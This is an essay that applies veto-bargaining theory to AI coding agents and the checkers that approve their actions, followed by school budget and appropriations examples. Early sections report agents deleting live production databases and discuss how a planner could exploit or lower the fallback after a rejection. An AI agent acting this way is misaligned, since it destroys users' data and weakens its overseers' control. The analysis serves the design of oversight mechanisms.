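# What happens after a veto: default outcomes and the power of an AI planner that proposes

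## Planners, veto holders and what follows a rejection

In veto-based delegation, one party alone decides which action to propose, and another party can only accept or reject it. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives examples from politics and business. Shareholders of American corporations vote yes or no on mergers that the board proposes, and creditors often have the right to refuse new borrowing. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model pursues a task by running commands and calling other software) now use this arrangement as a safeguard.

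Anyone who sets up such an arrangement must also decide what happens without approval. The British Parliament has two procedures for rules made under powers it has delegated. Under one, a rule fails unless Parliament approves it; under the other, it becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. This choice affects how much the proposer can get. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed this for local budget referendums, using what economists now call the setter model, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

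### A coding agent and its checker

Suppose an online shop's new checkout page needs changes to the shop's database. A coding agent writes them as a migration, a file of commands that run in order and alter the structure of the database's tables. The agent cannot run the file itself. A second program, the checker, reads the file and approves or rejects it.

Real checkers can be this terse. The one in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reviews a customer-service agent's actions, and its prompt allows only "APPROVE", or "REJECT" with a rule number and a reason. It must reject any database update that comes before the customer's identity is clear. The website in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is closer to the shop. The agent there submits all its work as proposed changes to the files and cannot write to the production database, the live one that customers depend on.

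Agents without such a barrier have done damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that in July 2026 a Claude Opus 5 agent repairing a database gave a migration command the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, and the command dropped all 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent production access, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A year earlier, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted production data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from production ones and announcing a "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can discuss a change but cannot touch the live code.

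OpenAI separates proposing from approving in its coding agent, Codex, because developers train the main agent to complete the user's task. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer with one narrow job is also easier to test and improve. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that rules on actions without seeing the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve them. Separation is not enough if the agent can ignore the verdict, so *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, also requires the controlling program to enforce it.

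People can check an agent's commands, but they do it badly at the pace the agent works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was measuring its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers guarding their own data may well do better. Still, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which looks like ordinary fatigue.

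### Why a veto is weaker than it looks

A checker that can block any migration an agent proposes can only choose between that migration and whatever follows a rejection. There may be a third migration that the checker would readily accept and that is better than both, but the checker can't approve it unless the agent writes it.

Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about voters. When two candidates compete for office, each has a reason to offer the budget the median voter likes best. A school board with the sole right to propose has no competitor, so voters cannot wait for someone else to offer the budget they want.

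Database tools have also put developers in this position. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026), writing for the company behind the migration tool Prisma, recalls that older versions of the tool responded to certain inconsistencies by prompting developers to wipe the database and start again. Developers who declined kept their data, but the inconsistency remained.

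Mylovanov gives the usual reasons why veto holders don't write their own proposals: they lack the formal right, the expertise or the time, or the work would cost them too much. All of these also apply to letting a software checker write its own migration, which would otherwise be an obvious remedy. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier can check so many actions because it produces only a single yes-or-no token for each. A checker able to write good migrations would cost about as much to run as the agent, so the shop might as well have the checker do the work.

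Giving reasons for a rejection helps, but it is much weaker than making a counter-proposal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan directly by adding or deleting steps. An "approver" mostly signs off on what the agent proposes. If she rejects the format it suggests for a report, it offers her other formats to choose from, so the agent still decides what her options are.

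### The vocabulary

The coding agent is the *planner* (or proposer), the person or part of a system that alone chooses which action to submit for approval. The checker is the *veto holder*, the person or part that can accept or reject a proposal but cannot propose an alternative.

The *default rule* determines what happens after a rejection, such as "leave the database as it is" or "call the engineer on duty". The outcome that the rule produces is the *reversion point*. The two need separate names because one rule can lead to very different outcomes. Leaving the database alone is harmless on a quiet day but expensive when the old checkout page is losing orders.

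The *reversion value*, written r, is how much the reversion point is worth to the veto holder. For a program, "worth" means how well an outcome meets the standard its designers gave it.

A party's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best. Suppose the shop's database has ten tables, and migrations differ only in how many tables they rewrite. The new page needs four rewritten, so the checker's ideal point is four. A clean rewrite of all ten best meets the agent's objective, so its ideal point is ten. The agent need not be hostile for the two to differ. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more schooling is valuable, and Anthropic describes much of the misbehaviour in its incident log, including attempted migrations against a production database, as overeagerness.

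*Leverage* is the most that a planner can take from the veto holder before rejection becomes her better choice. Suppose that the checker, who holds the veto, wants the agent to rewrite four tables in a database. A rejection leaves the database unchanged, and one table too many is as bad for her as one too few. Rewriting eight tables is then as bad for her as rewriting none, so the agent can propose eight and get them if a tie counts as approval. Its leverage is four tables beyond what the checker wanted.

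### What can follow a rejection

The simplest default is to stop, so the migration does not run and the database stays as it was. Some theoretical proposals for agents built from subagents, each with a veto over the whole agent, rely on this default. Another default is to ask the agent for a new proposal, with or without giving a reason for the refusal. A third is to hand the decision to a person, to a safe controller (a simple program that takes only actions known to be harmless), or to a trusted model, usually a weaker one, whose actions the designers are willing to run without the planner. Research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they work against their operators, also uses such defaults.

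Designers of current agents write down their defaults, usually under headings about errors and recovery. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, describes them under "Denials and failure behavior". After a denial, the agent must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue by a materially safer route, or it must stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn.

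Claude Code has a similar rule: after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over the approvals. When the program runs without a screen, Anthropic has it terminate instead, because there is no person to ask. The same planner and veto holder can therefore face different defaults depending on whether a person is available.

Other designs differ most in how they treat delay. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, separates "deny", which ends the attempt, from "defer", which suspends it until a person answers, a time limit expires or new information arrives. In *Right to History* (2026), an expired time limit counts as a rejection, and the agent loses a fifth of the budget reserved for a rejected action. OpenAI treats a timeout less severely and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove danger. The "escalate" operation in *A Five-Plane Reference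 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until a higher authority responds, whereas *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the agent work on other tasks or plan alternatives while it waits.

A veto can also trigger a substitute action. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns laboratory notebooks into instructions for scientific agents, lists a fallback for each kind of unsupported proposal. A proposal to skip a data file becomes a request for review. A proposal to truncate one becomes a milder adjustment if that adjustment has independent support, and a request for review otherwise.

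Some designs are less definite. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a failed check may lead to a retry, a fallback provider, another region, a human or termination. A veto holder who does not know which of these will follow has to guess at r. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. It separates responses that let the task continue, such as retrying or replanning, from those that withhold permission, such as halting, and calls for the rules governing both kinds of response to be set before anyone evaluates the system.

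Whether an agent stops or retries after a refusal can change the harm rate enough to make a safety test misleading. *agent-risk* (2026) points out that a log of runs in which every action went through doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal. To estimate the harm under two gates that let the agent retry, it used 7,200 such runs, restoring saved states and letting the agent continue from the moment of refusal. The estimates were within 0.015 of the harm rates in live tests, while simpler readings of the log got the harm wrong.

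It is less clear how often a second attempt succeeds. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of the denials it receives inside OpenAI. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of guardrails on five models, agents recovered from only 5.5% of denied actions after a bare refusal and from 9.1% when they also received feedback. The two studies define recovery differently. *LEANGUARD* counts cases in which the agent met the missing requirement and repeated the call, while OpenAI counts any acceptable route.

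### The worse the fallback, the more the planner can ask

In the shop example, changing only the default changes what the checker will accept, even though the agent and the checker keep the same abilities and aims. If a rejection now brings in an engineer who has time to rewrite two tables, the reversion point is two, which misses the checker's ideal by two. The checker will then refuse anything beyond six tables, and the agent's leverage falls from four to two. If instead the old checkout page has broken, leaving the database alone takes the shop offline. If the checker considers that worse than even a complete rewrite, it will accept a proposal to rewrite all ten tables.

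The central claim about vetoes is that the worse the reversion point is for the veto holder, the more the planner can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal write of the threat of reverting to the status quo, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Their argument assumes that the proposer knows what the voters want and that the law, not the proposer, sets the fallback. An AI planner may know less about what its checker wants, or may have more influence over the fallback.

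The claim also assumes that the veto holder weighs the proposal against the alternative, which some checkers don't do. The checker in *The Verifier Tax* must reject an update for an unidentified customer, however bad the consequences of refusing. No planner can win concessions from such a checker by pointing to a bad fallback. But the people who run the system still bear the consequences of refusals, and they decide how strict the checker is and whether to have one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless".

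Anthropic chose to let Claude continue after a denial partly because ending the session at every false alarm would have made long tasks impractical. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code usually interrupted the user for approval, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips all permission prompts.

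## The take-it-or-leave-it model and what the proposer gains

The claim that a bad fallback strengthens the proposer comes from Romer and Rosenthal's model of local budget votes. When they wrote, 22 American states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Typically, a board or bureau writes the coming year's budget, residents vote yes or no, and the law sets what the schools may spend if the budget fails. That amount might be last year's budget or zero.

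Romer and Rosenthal call the body that writes the budget the setter, and assume that it wants to spend as much as possible. They concede that real officials may not be so single-minded, but the assumption shows the effect of controlling the agenda most clearly. Each voter has an ideal level of spending, and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A voter accepts a proposal if it is at least as good for her as the fallback. The setter knows what everyone wants, so it looks for the largest budget that more than half of the voters will accept.

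### Why a worse fallback raises the budget

Suppose the fallback gets worse for everybody. For example, the state might withdraw a grant that helped pay for the schools after a no vote, so residents would pay more for the same teaching. Anyone who would have voted for a budget before will still vote for it, because the budget is the same and the alternative is worse. Every budget that could pass before can still pass, and some larger ones may now pass too. The setter therefore ends up with at least as much as before, which is Romer and Rosenthal's Proposition 1.

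Most changes to a fallback are not bad for everybody. Cutting it from $4 million to $2 million, for example, alarms parents but pleases residents who want low taxes. By Proposition 2, the two groups do not cancel each other out, provided that the fallback is below the median voter's ideal and that the same taxes would pay for the fallback and the proposal.

Suppose the proposed budget is $9 million and the fallback is cut from $4 million to $2 million. A resident who prefers 9 to 4 must have an ideal budget above 4. For her, 2 is even worse than 4, so she still votes yes after the cut. A resident who welcomes the cut must have an ideal budget below 4, so she was already voting no. Lowering the fallback can therefore win votes for the proposal but cannot lose any.

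The result holds only when the fallback budget is below the median voter's ideal. If the fallback is at or above that level, no larger budget can win a majority, so the setter does best to leave the fallback in place.

### The old bridge

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate their result with a highway department that wants to tear down a bridge and build a new one, paid for by a special tax. The department proposes an amount to spend, and three voters compare the new bridge and its tax with the bridge they have. If the old bridge is good, they approve a modest replacement or none. If it is close to collapse, two of the three will accept a very expensive replacement, so the department proposes one.

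In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition helps determine whether to build a new one but does not affect the new bridge's best size. When the department controls the agenda, the size also depends on the old bridge's condition. With the worst old bridges, the approved spending is so high that all three voters would prefer a cheaper replacement, but a majority still votes for the expensive one because the department has not offered a cheaper one.

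The voter with the middle ideal does not always decide the outcome. As the old bridge improves, the decisive voter in the example changes from voter 2 to voter 1, then to voter 3, back to voter 2 and finally to voter 1. The department needs to know how much spending each voter will accept before she prefers the old bridge, which depends on both her ideal and how quickly extra spending lowers her satisfaction.

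### The outcome formula

With a single veto holder, the model reduces to a short formula. Cameron and McCarty (2004) derive it in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* for an American president who can veto bills from Congress. Their version lets Congress override a veto, but the formula is simpler without overrides.

Suppose a town library writes its own budget and the town council can only approve or reject it. The council, as veto holder, would most like a rise of 2%, so its ideal point is V = 2. The library, as proposer, would most like a rise of 10%, so its ideal point is P = 10. If a rejection freezes the budget, the reversion point is q = 0.

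The freeze is V − q, or two points, below the council's ideal. A rise of x% that exceeds the ideal is x − V points above it. If the council cares only about the distance from its ideal, it will accept that rise as long as x − V is no larger than V − q, which means x ≤ 2V − q. The council will therefore accept any rise up to 4%.

The library then chooses the acceptable rise closest to its own ideal. If that ideal is within the council's limit, the library simply proposes it. Otherwise it proposes the limit. When q is below V and V is below P,

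outcome = the smaller of P and 2V − q.

The town's default rule might instead be an automatic rise or a cut. The table shows what the library gets under different rules.

| Change in the budget after a rejection (q) | Largest rise the council accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7% rise | 7% | 7% |
| 2% rise | 2% | 2% |
| freeze | 4% | 4% |
| 2% cut | 6% | 6% |
| 6% cut | 10% | 10% |
| 8% cut | 12% | 10% |

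When the default lies between the 2% rise and the 6% cut, each point it moves away from the council's ideal lets the library move the budget one point further the other way. The library's gain stops growing once the budget reaches the library's own ideal. A default of an 8% cut would let the library pass a 12% rise, but that is more than it wants.

The one-for-one rate assumes that the council minds overspending and underspending equally. If overspending bothers it only half as much, each point cut from the default gains the library two points. With a freeze as the default, the library could then get a 6% rise, and with a 2% cut it could get the full 10%. If overspending bothers the council twice as much as underspending, each point cut from the default gains the library only half a point, and the same two defaults would produce rises of 3% and 4%. The veto holder's tastes therefore change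 the rate but not the direction of the effect.

The formula still holds when losses grow faster than the distance, for example when missing by four is much more than twice as bad as missing by two, as long as the losses are symmetric. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, assume that the loss grows with the square of the distance, and set the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. If both sides know the veto holder's ideal and it lies between 0 and one half, the proposer offers twice that ideal, which is 2V − q with q = 0.

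The first row of the table shows gridlock. With an automatic rise of 7%, the council would approve a smaller rise, but the library will not propose one. The library would like a larger rise, which the council will reject. The budget therefore goes up by 7%, and the library has no need to propose anything. The same happens for any q between V and P. A default that favours the proposer can hurt the veto holder as much as one that threatens her. In this example, the council does best when a rejection produces the 2% rise it wants.

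If q lies beyond both ideals, the two sides agree again. With an automatic rise of 12%, even the library would think the budget too large, so it would propose 10% and the council would accept.

### What the veto holder keeps

Without a veto, the library would raise its budget by 10%. If the council can veto the increase and the default is a freeze, the library proposes 4% instead. The council's ideal is a 2% rise, so a 4% rise and a freeze both miss it by two points. The council's preferences therefore affect the outcome, but it ends up no better off than if it had refused. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, describe a proposer in this position as targeting the veto holder precisely.

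The party with the veto gains something when the proposer's ideal falls short of the most that party would accept. With an 8% cut as the default, the council accepts a 10% rise because it is eight points from the council's ideal of a 2% rise, while the cut is ten points away. The council would have accepted a slightly larger rise, but the library had no reason to propose one because 10% was its ideal.

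The council never rejects anything in these cases, because the library knows in advance what the council would refuse and doesn't propose it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power of a veto can't be inferred from the number of vetoes. In the library example, the council's veto takes six points off the budget when the default is a freeze and none when the default is a 6% cut, yet there are no rejections in either case. Similarly, if an AI checker almost never rejects a proposal, the planner may have learned to stay within limits that matter, or the limits may be so loose that there is nothing to refuse.

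### Why starting from zero can strengthen an agency

In the model, requiring voters' approval for every dollar can leave them worse off than requiring it for only some of the spending, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". Suppose a district's voters most want to spend $8 million on schools. If the board needs their approval for all of it, a no vote closes the schools, and by the formula the voters will accept as much as $16 million to avoid that. If the law allows the board to spend $6 million without asking, they will accept no more than $10 million.

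They extended the point to a reform then popular in Washington. Under zero-base budgeting, an agency must justify its entire budget from zero, not only the increase over last year. Senator Edmund Muskie's bill S. 2925 combined zero-base review with a "sunset" rule, under which programs end unless Congress renews them. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals*, critics thought this was too much for the bureaucracy to handle at once, and the bill died in committee.

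The aim was to end programs that had outlived their use, but Romer and Rosenthal worried about the programs that Congress wanted to keep. If agencies control the proposals and Congress is unwilling to let an activity stop, a fallback of zero is a threat that helps the agency. They thought this especially likely if the extra reviews overloaded the committees, which might then stop examining budgets carefully. They suggested that a fallback above zero would control spending better for important programs.

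Under the formula, an agency can get up to 2V when q = 0. If Congress has no use for the program, V is also zero and the agency gets nothing, as the reformers hoped. If Congress wants to spend $10 million on it, the agency can get as much as $20 million. A fallback of last year's budget has the opposite effects. Gridlock keeps the useless program funded. But if last year's budget was $9 million, the agency that Congress values can get no more than $11 million. Whether a zero base saves money overall depends on how much of the government consists of programs Congress has no use for.

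Romer and Rosenthal called this part of their paper speculative, and later experience is not a clean test of it. President Carter brought zero-base budgeting to the federal government in 1977, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), agencies had to prepare a series of packages for different levels of funding. The reviewer could therefore choose among several options, whereas the setter in the model offers one. In 1979 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that the first two years had increased the work of preparing budgets and had generated only limited optimism in the agencies it studied. The heavier workload fits one part of the worry, but it doesn't show that agencies got more money.

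Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found that American states with sunset programs spent less. The savings seemed to come from closer oversight by legislators, not from closing obsolete agencies, and were most strongly associated with the programs that carried out the most reviews. This seems to conflict with Romer and Rosenthal's prediction, but the two are compatible because the prediction was for cases without a careful review in which people who want lower spending can help shape the proposals. Waller's finding suggests that a legislature can offset a bad fallback by taking part in writing the budget.

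### The running example

Budgets have an ideal size, but for many questions about AI planners we only need to ask how much the planner takes. Suppose a finished job is worth 10 to the veto holder, in thousands of dollars, for example. Every plan the planner can submit would finish the job but also take x of that value for the planner's own ends. In the online shop, x might be computing time the coding agent spends on some other goal, or the cost of maintaining a much larger rewrite than the shop needed.

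If the veto holder accepts, she keeps 10 − x. If she refuses, she gets the reversion value, r. She therefore accepts when

10 − x ≥ r,

which means that x can be at most 10 − r. A planner that wants as much as possible, and knows r, takes exactly that. (As in the referendum model, she accepts when the two are equally good.)

If the default leaves her with nothing, r = 0 and the planner can take all 10. If the default is worth 3 to her, the planner can take 7. She gets r in both cases, however valuable the finished job is. Raising r by one gives her one more and leaves the planner with one less.

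A refusal can also leave her worse off than if the job had never begun. Suppose it leaves the shop's database half converted, a loss of 5. Then r = −5, and she would accept a plan that takes 15. The planner can take that much only if the plan gives it access to something beyond the value of the job, such as the shop's other data or its computing budget. If r is above 10, she refuses even a plan that takes nothing, because she is better off without the job.

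The formula does not include how much the planner would lose from a refusal, so an agent that badly needs approval takes as much as one that hardly cares, provided that both prefer a successful plan to a refusal. In ordinary haggling, the veto holder could use the planner's eagerness to demand better terms, but in this model she has no way to make a demand.

When r = 0, the example resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Cameron and McCarty point out that, unlike veto bargaining, this game has no ideal point at which the proposer stops asking for more and no gridlock between two ideal points. The running example also leaves out both features. It suits a planner that can always use more, but it would overstate the demands of one that wants a particular thing and then stops.

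### What the model assumes

Rosenthal (1990) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model he developed with Romer puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the model, a single proposer makes one offer, knows what the veto holder wants and cannot change the default. The veto holder cannot commit in advance to refusing an offer she would rather accept.

The leverage comes from having a single proposer, because a rival budget would push the library towards the council's 2%. Romer and Rosenthal note that people who want low spending would gain a lot from such competition, but that organizing it may be expensive. They leave open whether competition would remove the proposer's advantage or only reduce it.

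When several people share the veto, open competition may never settle on an option. In the bridge example, this happens for some conditions of the old bridge, because a majority can be found against every option, including keeping the bridge. A setter with sole control always produces a decision. Open competition also produces one when a single person with consistent preferences holds the veto.

Cameron and McCarty describe work by the political scientist David Primo showing that, with full information, where the proposer knows what the veto holder wants, repeated offers lead to the same outcome as a single one. Repeated offers can change the outcome when the proposer learns something from a refusal. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had already considered sequences of elections and uncertainty about who will turn out.

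A veto holder can benefit a good deal when the proposer is unsure what she wants. Suppose the library doesn't know whether the council would like a rise of 2% or only 1%, and the default is a freeze. The library can play safe and propose 2%, which the council will accept in either case and which gives a council that wanted 2% exactly what it wanted. Or it can propose 4%, which will pass only if the council's ideal is 2%. If the library cares equally about each percentage point, Cameron and McCarty's calculation shows that the gamble is worthwhile when the chance that the council wants only 1% is below one half. Vetoes can happen when this gamble fails.

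*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) extends the take-it-or-leave-it model by letting the proposer offer a menu of options, from which the veto holder may choose one or reject them all. When the proposer thinks a veto is a serious risk, its best menu can include every option between the status quo and its own ideal. The veto holder then often gets her favourite outcome.

The council may also be unsure what rise is best. Suppose it sees a three-in-four chance that the right rise is 1% and a one-in-four chance that it is 5%, which gives an average of 2%. If its loss grows with the square of the distance from the right rise, as Kim and colleagues assume, only this average matters, and the council will accept up to 4% to avoid a freeze. If its loss grows in proportion to the distance, the average alone doesn't determine what it will accept, and in this case it will accept no more than 3%. Both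 calculations assume that the council can see what the proposal contains, which a checker facing a long and complicated plan may not be able to do.

Romer and Rosenthal also take the default as given, but they observe that an agency may well prefer a rule with a low fallback, so a proposer who could influence the default would have a motive to lower it. In the library example, that motive ends once a rejection means a 6% cut, because the library then already gets its 10% and would gain nothing from a harsher default. The planner in the running example has no such limit, and an AI agent that can act before it asks for approval may be able to lower r itself.

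The last assumption is that the veto holder cannot commit. In the running example with r = 0, she could announce that she will refuse any plan that takes more than 1. A planner that believed her would take 1, since a refusal would leave it with nothing. But if it submits a plan that takes 9 anyway, accepting leaves her with 1 and refusing leaves her with 0. She therefore has a reason to accept despite her announcement, and a planner that expects this will ignore the announcement.

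The planner loses much of its advantage if the veto holder can commit to rejecting certain plans. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) find that she will then reject some plans that would benefit both sides, because this pushes the proposer to choose plans that are better for her. When she refuses such a plan, she gives up its benefits, so she has to weigh that loss against the gain from better proposals.

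It is less clear that politicians can make such commitments. Presidents often threaten vetoes, and *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, by Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, tests two explanations of these threats against 443 episodes of bargaining between presidents and Congress. In one, the president can commit to a veto. In the other, developed by the economist Steven Matthews, a threat doesn't bind the president, but it can still win concessions because Congress learns something from it about what the president wants. Cameron and McCarty report that the evidence strongly supports Matthews's model.

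A software checker that follows a fixed rule is already committed in this way, as long as its developers keep the rule. A planner that expects the developers to relax the rule has less reason to offer a better plan.

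## Evidence from school budgets, laboratory games and language models

The setter model predicts that proposers ask for more when the fallback is bad, and that veto holders agree to it. Either prediction could be wrong. A school board may not want the largest budget it can get, or may misjudge what voters will accept. Voters may reject a greedy proposal even if the fallback leaves them worse off. A good test needs fallbacks that differ for reasons unrelated to what people want now, and Oregon's school districts happened to have such fallbacks.

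### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon law let each school district spend a certain amount every year without a vote, and voters had to approve anything above it. The amount went back to the district's spending in 1916. In the simplified version that Romer and Rosenthal give,

fallback = base × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where the base is a figure tied to spending in 1916 and t is the current year. A base of $10,000 had grown to about $246,500 by 1971. Many districts had no base at all, so their fallback under the formula was zero every year.

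School boards could not change the formula, and current spending did not affect it. If rival groups had competed to propose budgets, the fallback should have made no difference. The setter model instead predicts that districts with a small base will spend more than otherwise similar districts with a large one.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested this on 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They allowed for differences in family income, pupils per family and the cost of extra spending to a typical household. They also expected the threat to change sharply at the level of spending needed to keep the schools open. Below that level, the exact fallback should not matter, because a school would close with $50 per pupil just as it would with nothing.

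They put the level at $211 per pupil, when the average first proposal was $957. Boards with a fallback just below $211 proposed 14.3% more than boards with a fallback just above it. Both groups may have been getting more than their voters' ideal, so the 14.3% may not be the whole effect of controlling the agenda. Failed votes had closed some districts' schools for several months, so the threat was real.

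Voters responded to the fallback they believed in. Districts also received state aid, on average $229 per pupil, which they kept if a vote failed. Voters behaved as if almost none of this money existed. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the $211 threshold. Voters in a substantial number of districts therefore seem to have approved larger budgets to avoid a closure that the aid might have prevented. A planner could gain in the same way from a checker that underestimates its own fallback.

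Among districts above the threshold, where the fallback would keep the schools open, boards with a higher fallback proposed larger budgets, by about 1.8% for each 10% difference in the fallback. The simple model's outcome formula predicts the opposite. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, which allowed for uncertain turnout, had left the direction open. A likely reason for the result is that a board with a comfortable fallback loses less from a defeat, so it is more willing to risk proposing a larger budget. The loss from a defeat makes a proposer more careful only when it doesn't know exactly what will pass.

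Boards had to guess how much voters would accept. If they had known, every budget would have passed narrowly, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. The average result, about 53.5% in favour, was still close to the model's prediction. A board that misjudged its voters and asked for $50 per pupil too much could expect about 45% of the vote instead of 53.5%, according to the estimates.

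After losing the first vote, most boards cut their budgets little or not at all. Sixteen of the 42 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Even so, 25 districts passed a budget on the second vote, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suspect that the defeat led more parents who feared a closure to vote, and that some opponents changed their minds as the closure came nearer. They point to a Michigan district where a budget failed and then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children turned out. People may fear a fallback more once they have started to experience it.

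District size seems to matter too. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986, finds that large districts relied on inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than people wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar difference among 544 New York districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps boards in small districts are less willing to threaten voters they meet in daily life, or know those voters better.

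### The safety net of 1987

One weakness of comparing districts is that a district with a tiny base in 1916 may since have become a suburb full of young families, who would want to spend more on schools regardless of the fallback. Income and family size capture only part of such differences. Changing the fallback within the same districts would give more convincing evidence.

In 1987, Oregon changed what happened when voters rejected a school levy. Schools there had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures* records that 56% of voters approved an amendment in May, which people called the safety net. The text, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Section 11a*, allowed a district to levy as much for running its schools as it had the year before,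 without a new vote. For a district with no base, the fallback rose from nothing to the previous year's levy.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter*. They found that the safety net, which lasted in this form until 1990, sharply limited a board's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is the most direct evidence that the default rule matters, because the same boards proposed budgets to much the same voters under a new rule. But it was not a controlled experiment, because the whole state changed at once and a weak economy had been making Oregonians reluctant to pay more for schools.

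By late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 15% of its pupils, were running on the safety net. In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy two weeks after the school year began, and the district cut 50 teachers and all its sports. The superintendent in Gresham complained to the Monitor that the safety net had given communities "a false sense of security". This is roughly what one would expect from the model, because a resident who disliked the levy could now vote against it without closing the schools.

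The new fallback froze the levy in dollars, so the levy bought less each year as prices rose. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported that 48 districts had come under the safety net by May 1989. One of them, in Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees in two years, had no music, art or physical-education teachers, and for a time had stopped all its school buses. Critics called the safety net a "safety noose". Raising the fallback deprived the boards of a threat, but it did not ensure that boards and voters would agree on something better.

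### The president's veto over spending

In Oregon, the fallback changed while voters' wishes stayed much the same. Annual bargaining over US federal spending allows a different test, because the veto holder's wishes change under a constant fallback.

Congress passes bills that fund federal agencies, and the president can sign or veto them. If no bill is in force when the financial year begins, an agency's funding legally falls to zero. In practice, Congress passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. For over a century, these resolutions have usually let an agency spend at last year's rate or the pending bill's rate, whichever is lower, so the real fallback is low but predictable.

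Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, argue that this fallback makes the veto useful only to a president who wants to spend less than Congress does. Suppose an agency received $100 million last year, the stopgap would give it the same amount, and Congress wants to give it $120 million. A president who wants $105 million would prefer the stopgap to Congress's figure, so a veto threat is believable. Ignoring overrides, Congress does best to offer $110 million, which the president likes as much as the stopgap.

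A president who wants $130 million cannot credibly threaten a veto, because a veto would replace $120 million with $100 million, which is further from what the president wants. Congress can therefore pass the figure it prefers and ignore the president's request.

To test this, Kiewiet and McCubbins compared requests with final appropriations in 1,230 cases from 43 agencies between 1948 and 1979. They measured both relative to the previous year's figure. When the president wanted less than Congress, a 10% higher request was associated with an appropriation about 10% higher. When the president wanted more, it was associated with an appropriation only about 4.6% higher. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

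Congressional politics showed the reverse pattern. When the president wanted more funding for an agency than Congress did, 10% more Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee raised the agency's funding by about 2%, and an election year raised it by about 3%. When the president wanted less, neither had a noticeable effect. The veto record also fits. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, none of them for spending too little.

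The model predicts that a president who wants more money will have no influence, but the 4.6% shows that such presidents had some. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest that this influence came from informal powers, or from Congress bundling many agencies into one bill, which lets a president trade one item for another. Their method also has a problem, because they judged who wanted more by comparing the request with the final appropriation, the figure they were trying to explain. They corrected for this by using estimated probabilities instead of a simple split, but evidence from a fallback that changed for outside reasons, as in Oregon, is easier to trust.

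Farm price supports show that the fallback, not the presidency itself, determines whether the veto helps a president who wants to spend more or one who wants to spend less. If Congress and the president fail to agree, the supports revert to levels set by a 1938 law, which were much higher than the levels in force when Kiewiet and McCubbins were writing. The veto therefore helps only a president who wants to spend more on these supports.

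No law requires the stopgap formula, so the House committee that writes the spending bills could try to exploit the legal fallback of zero by forcing a choice between its own figures and a closed agency. Kiewiet and McCubbins think this threat would rarely be believable, since the committee's members would suffer from the closure too. If the members were willing to go through with it, the rest of Congress would find this intolerable and could punish them. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the formula as an insurance policy against extortion by the committee.

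### Committees in the laboratory

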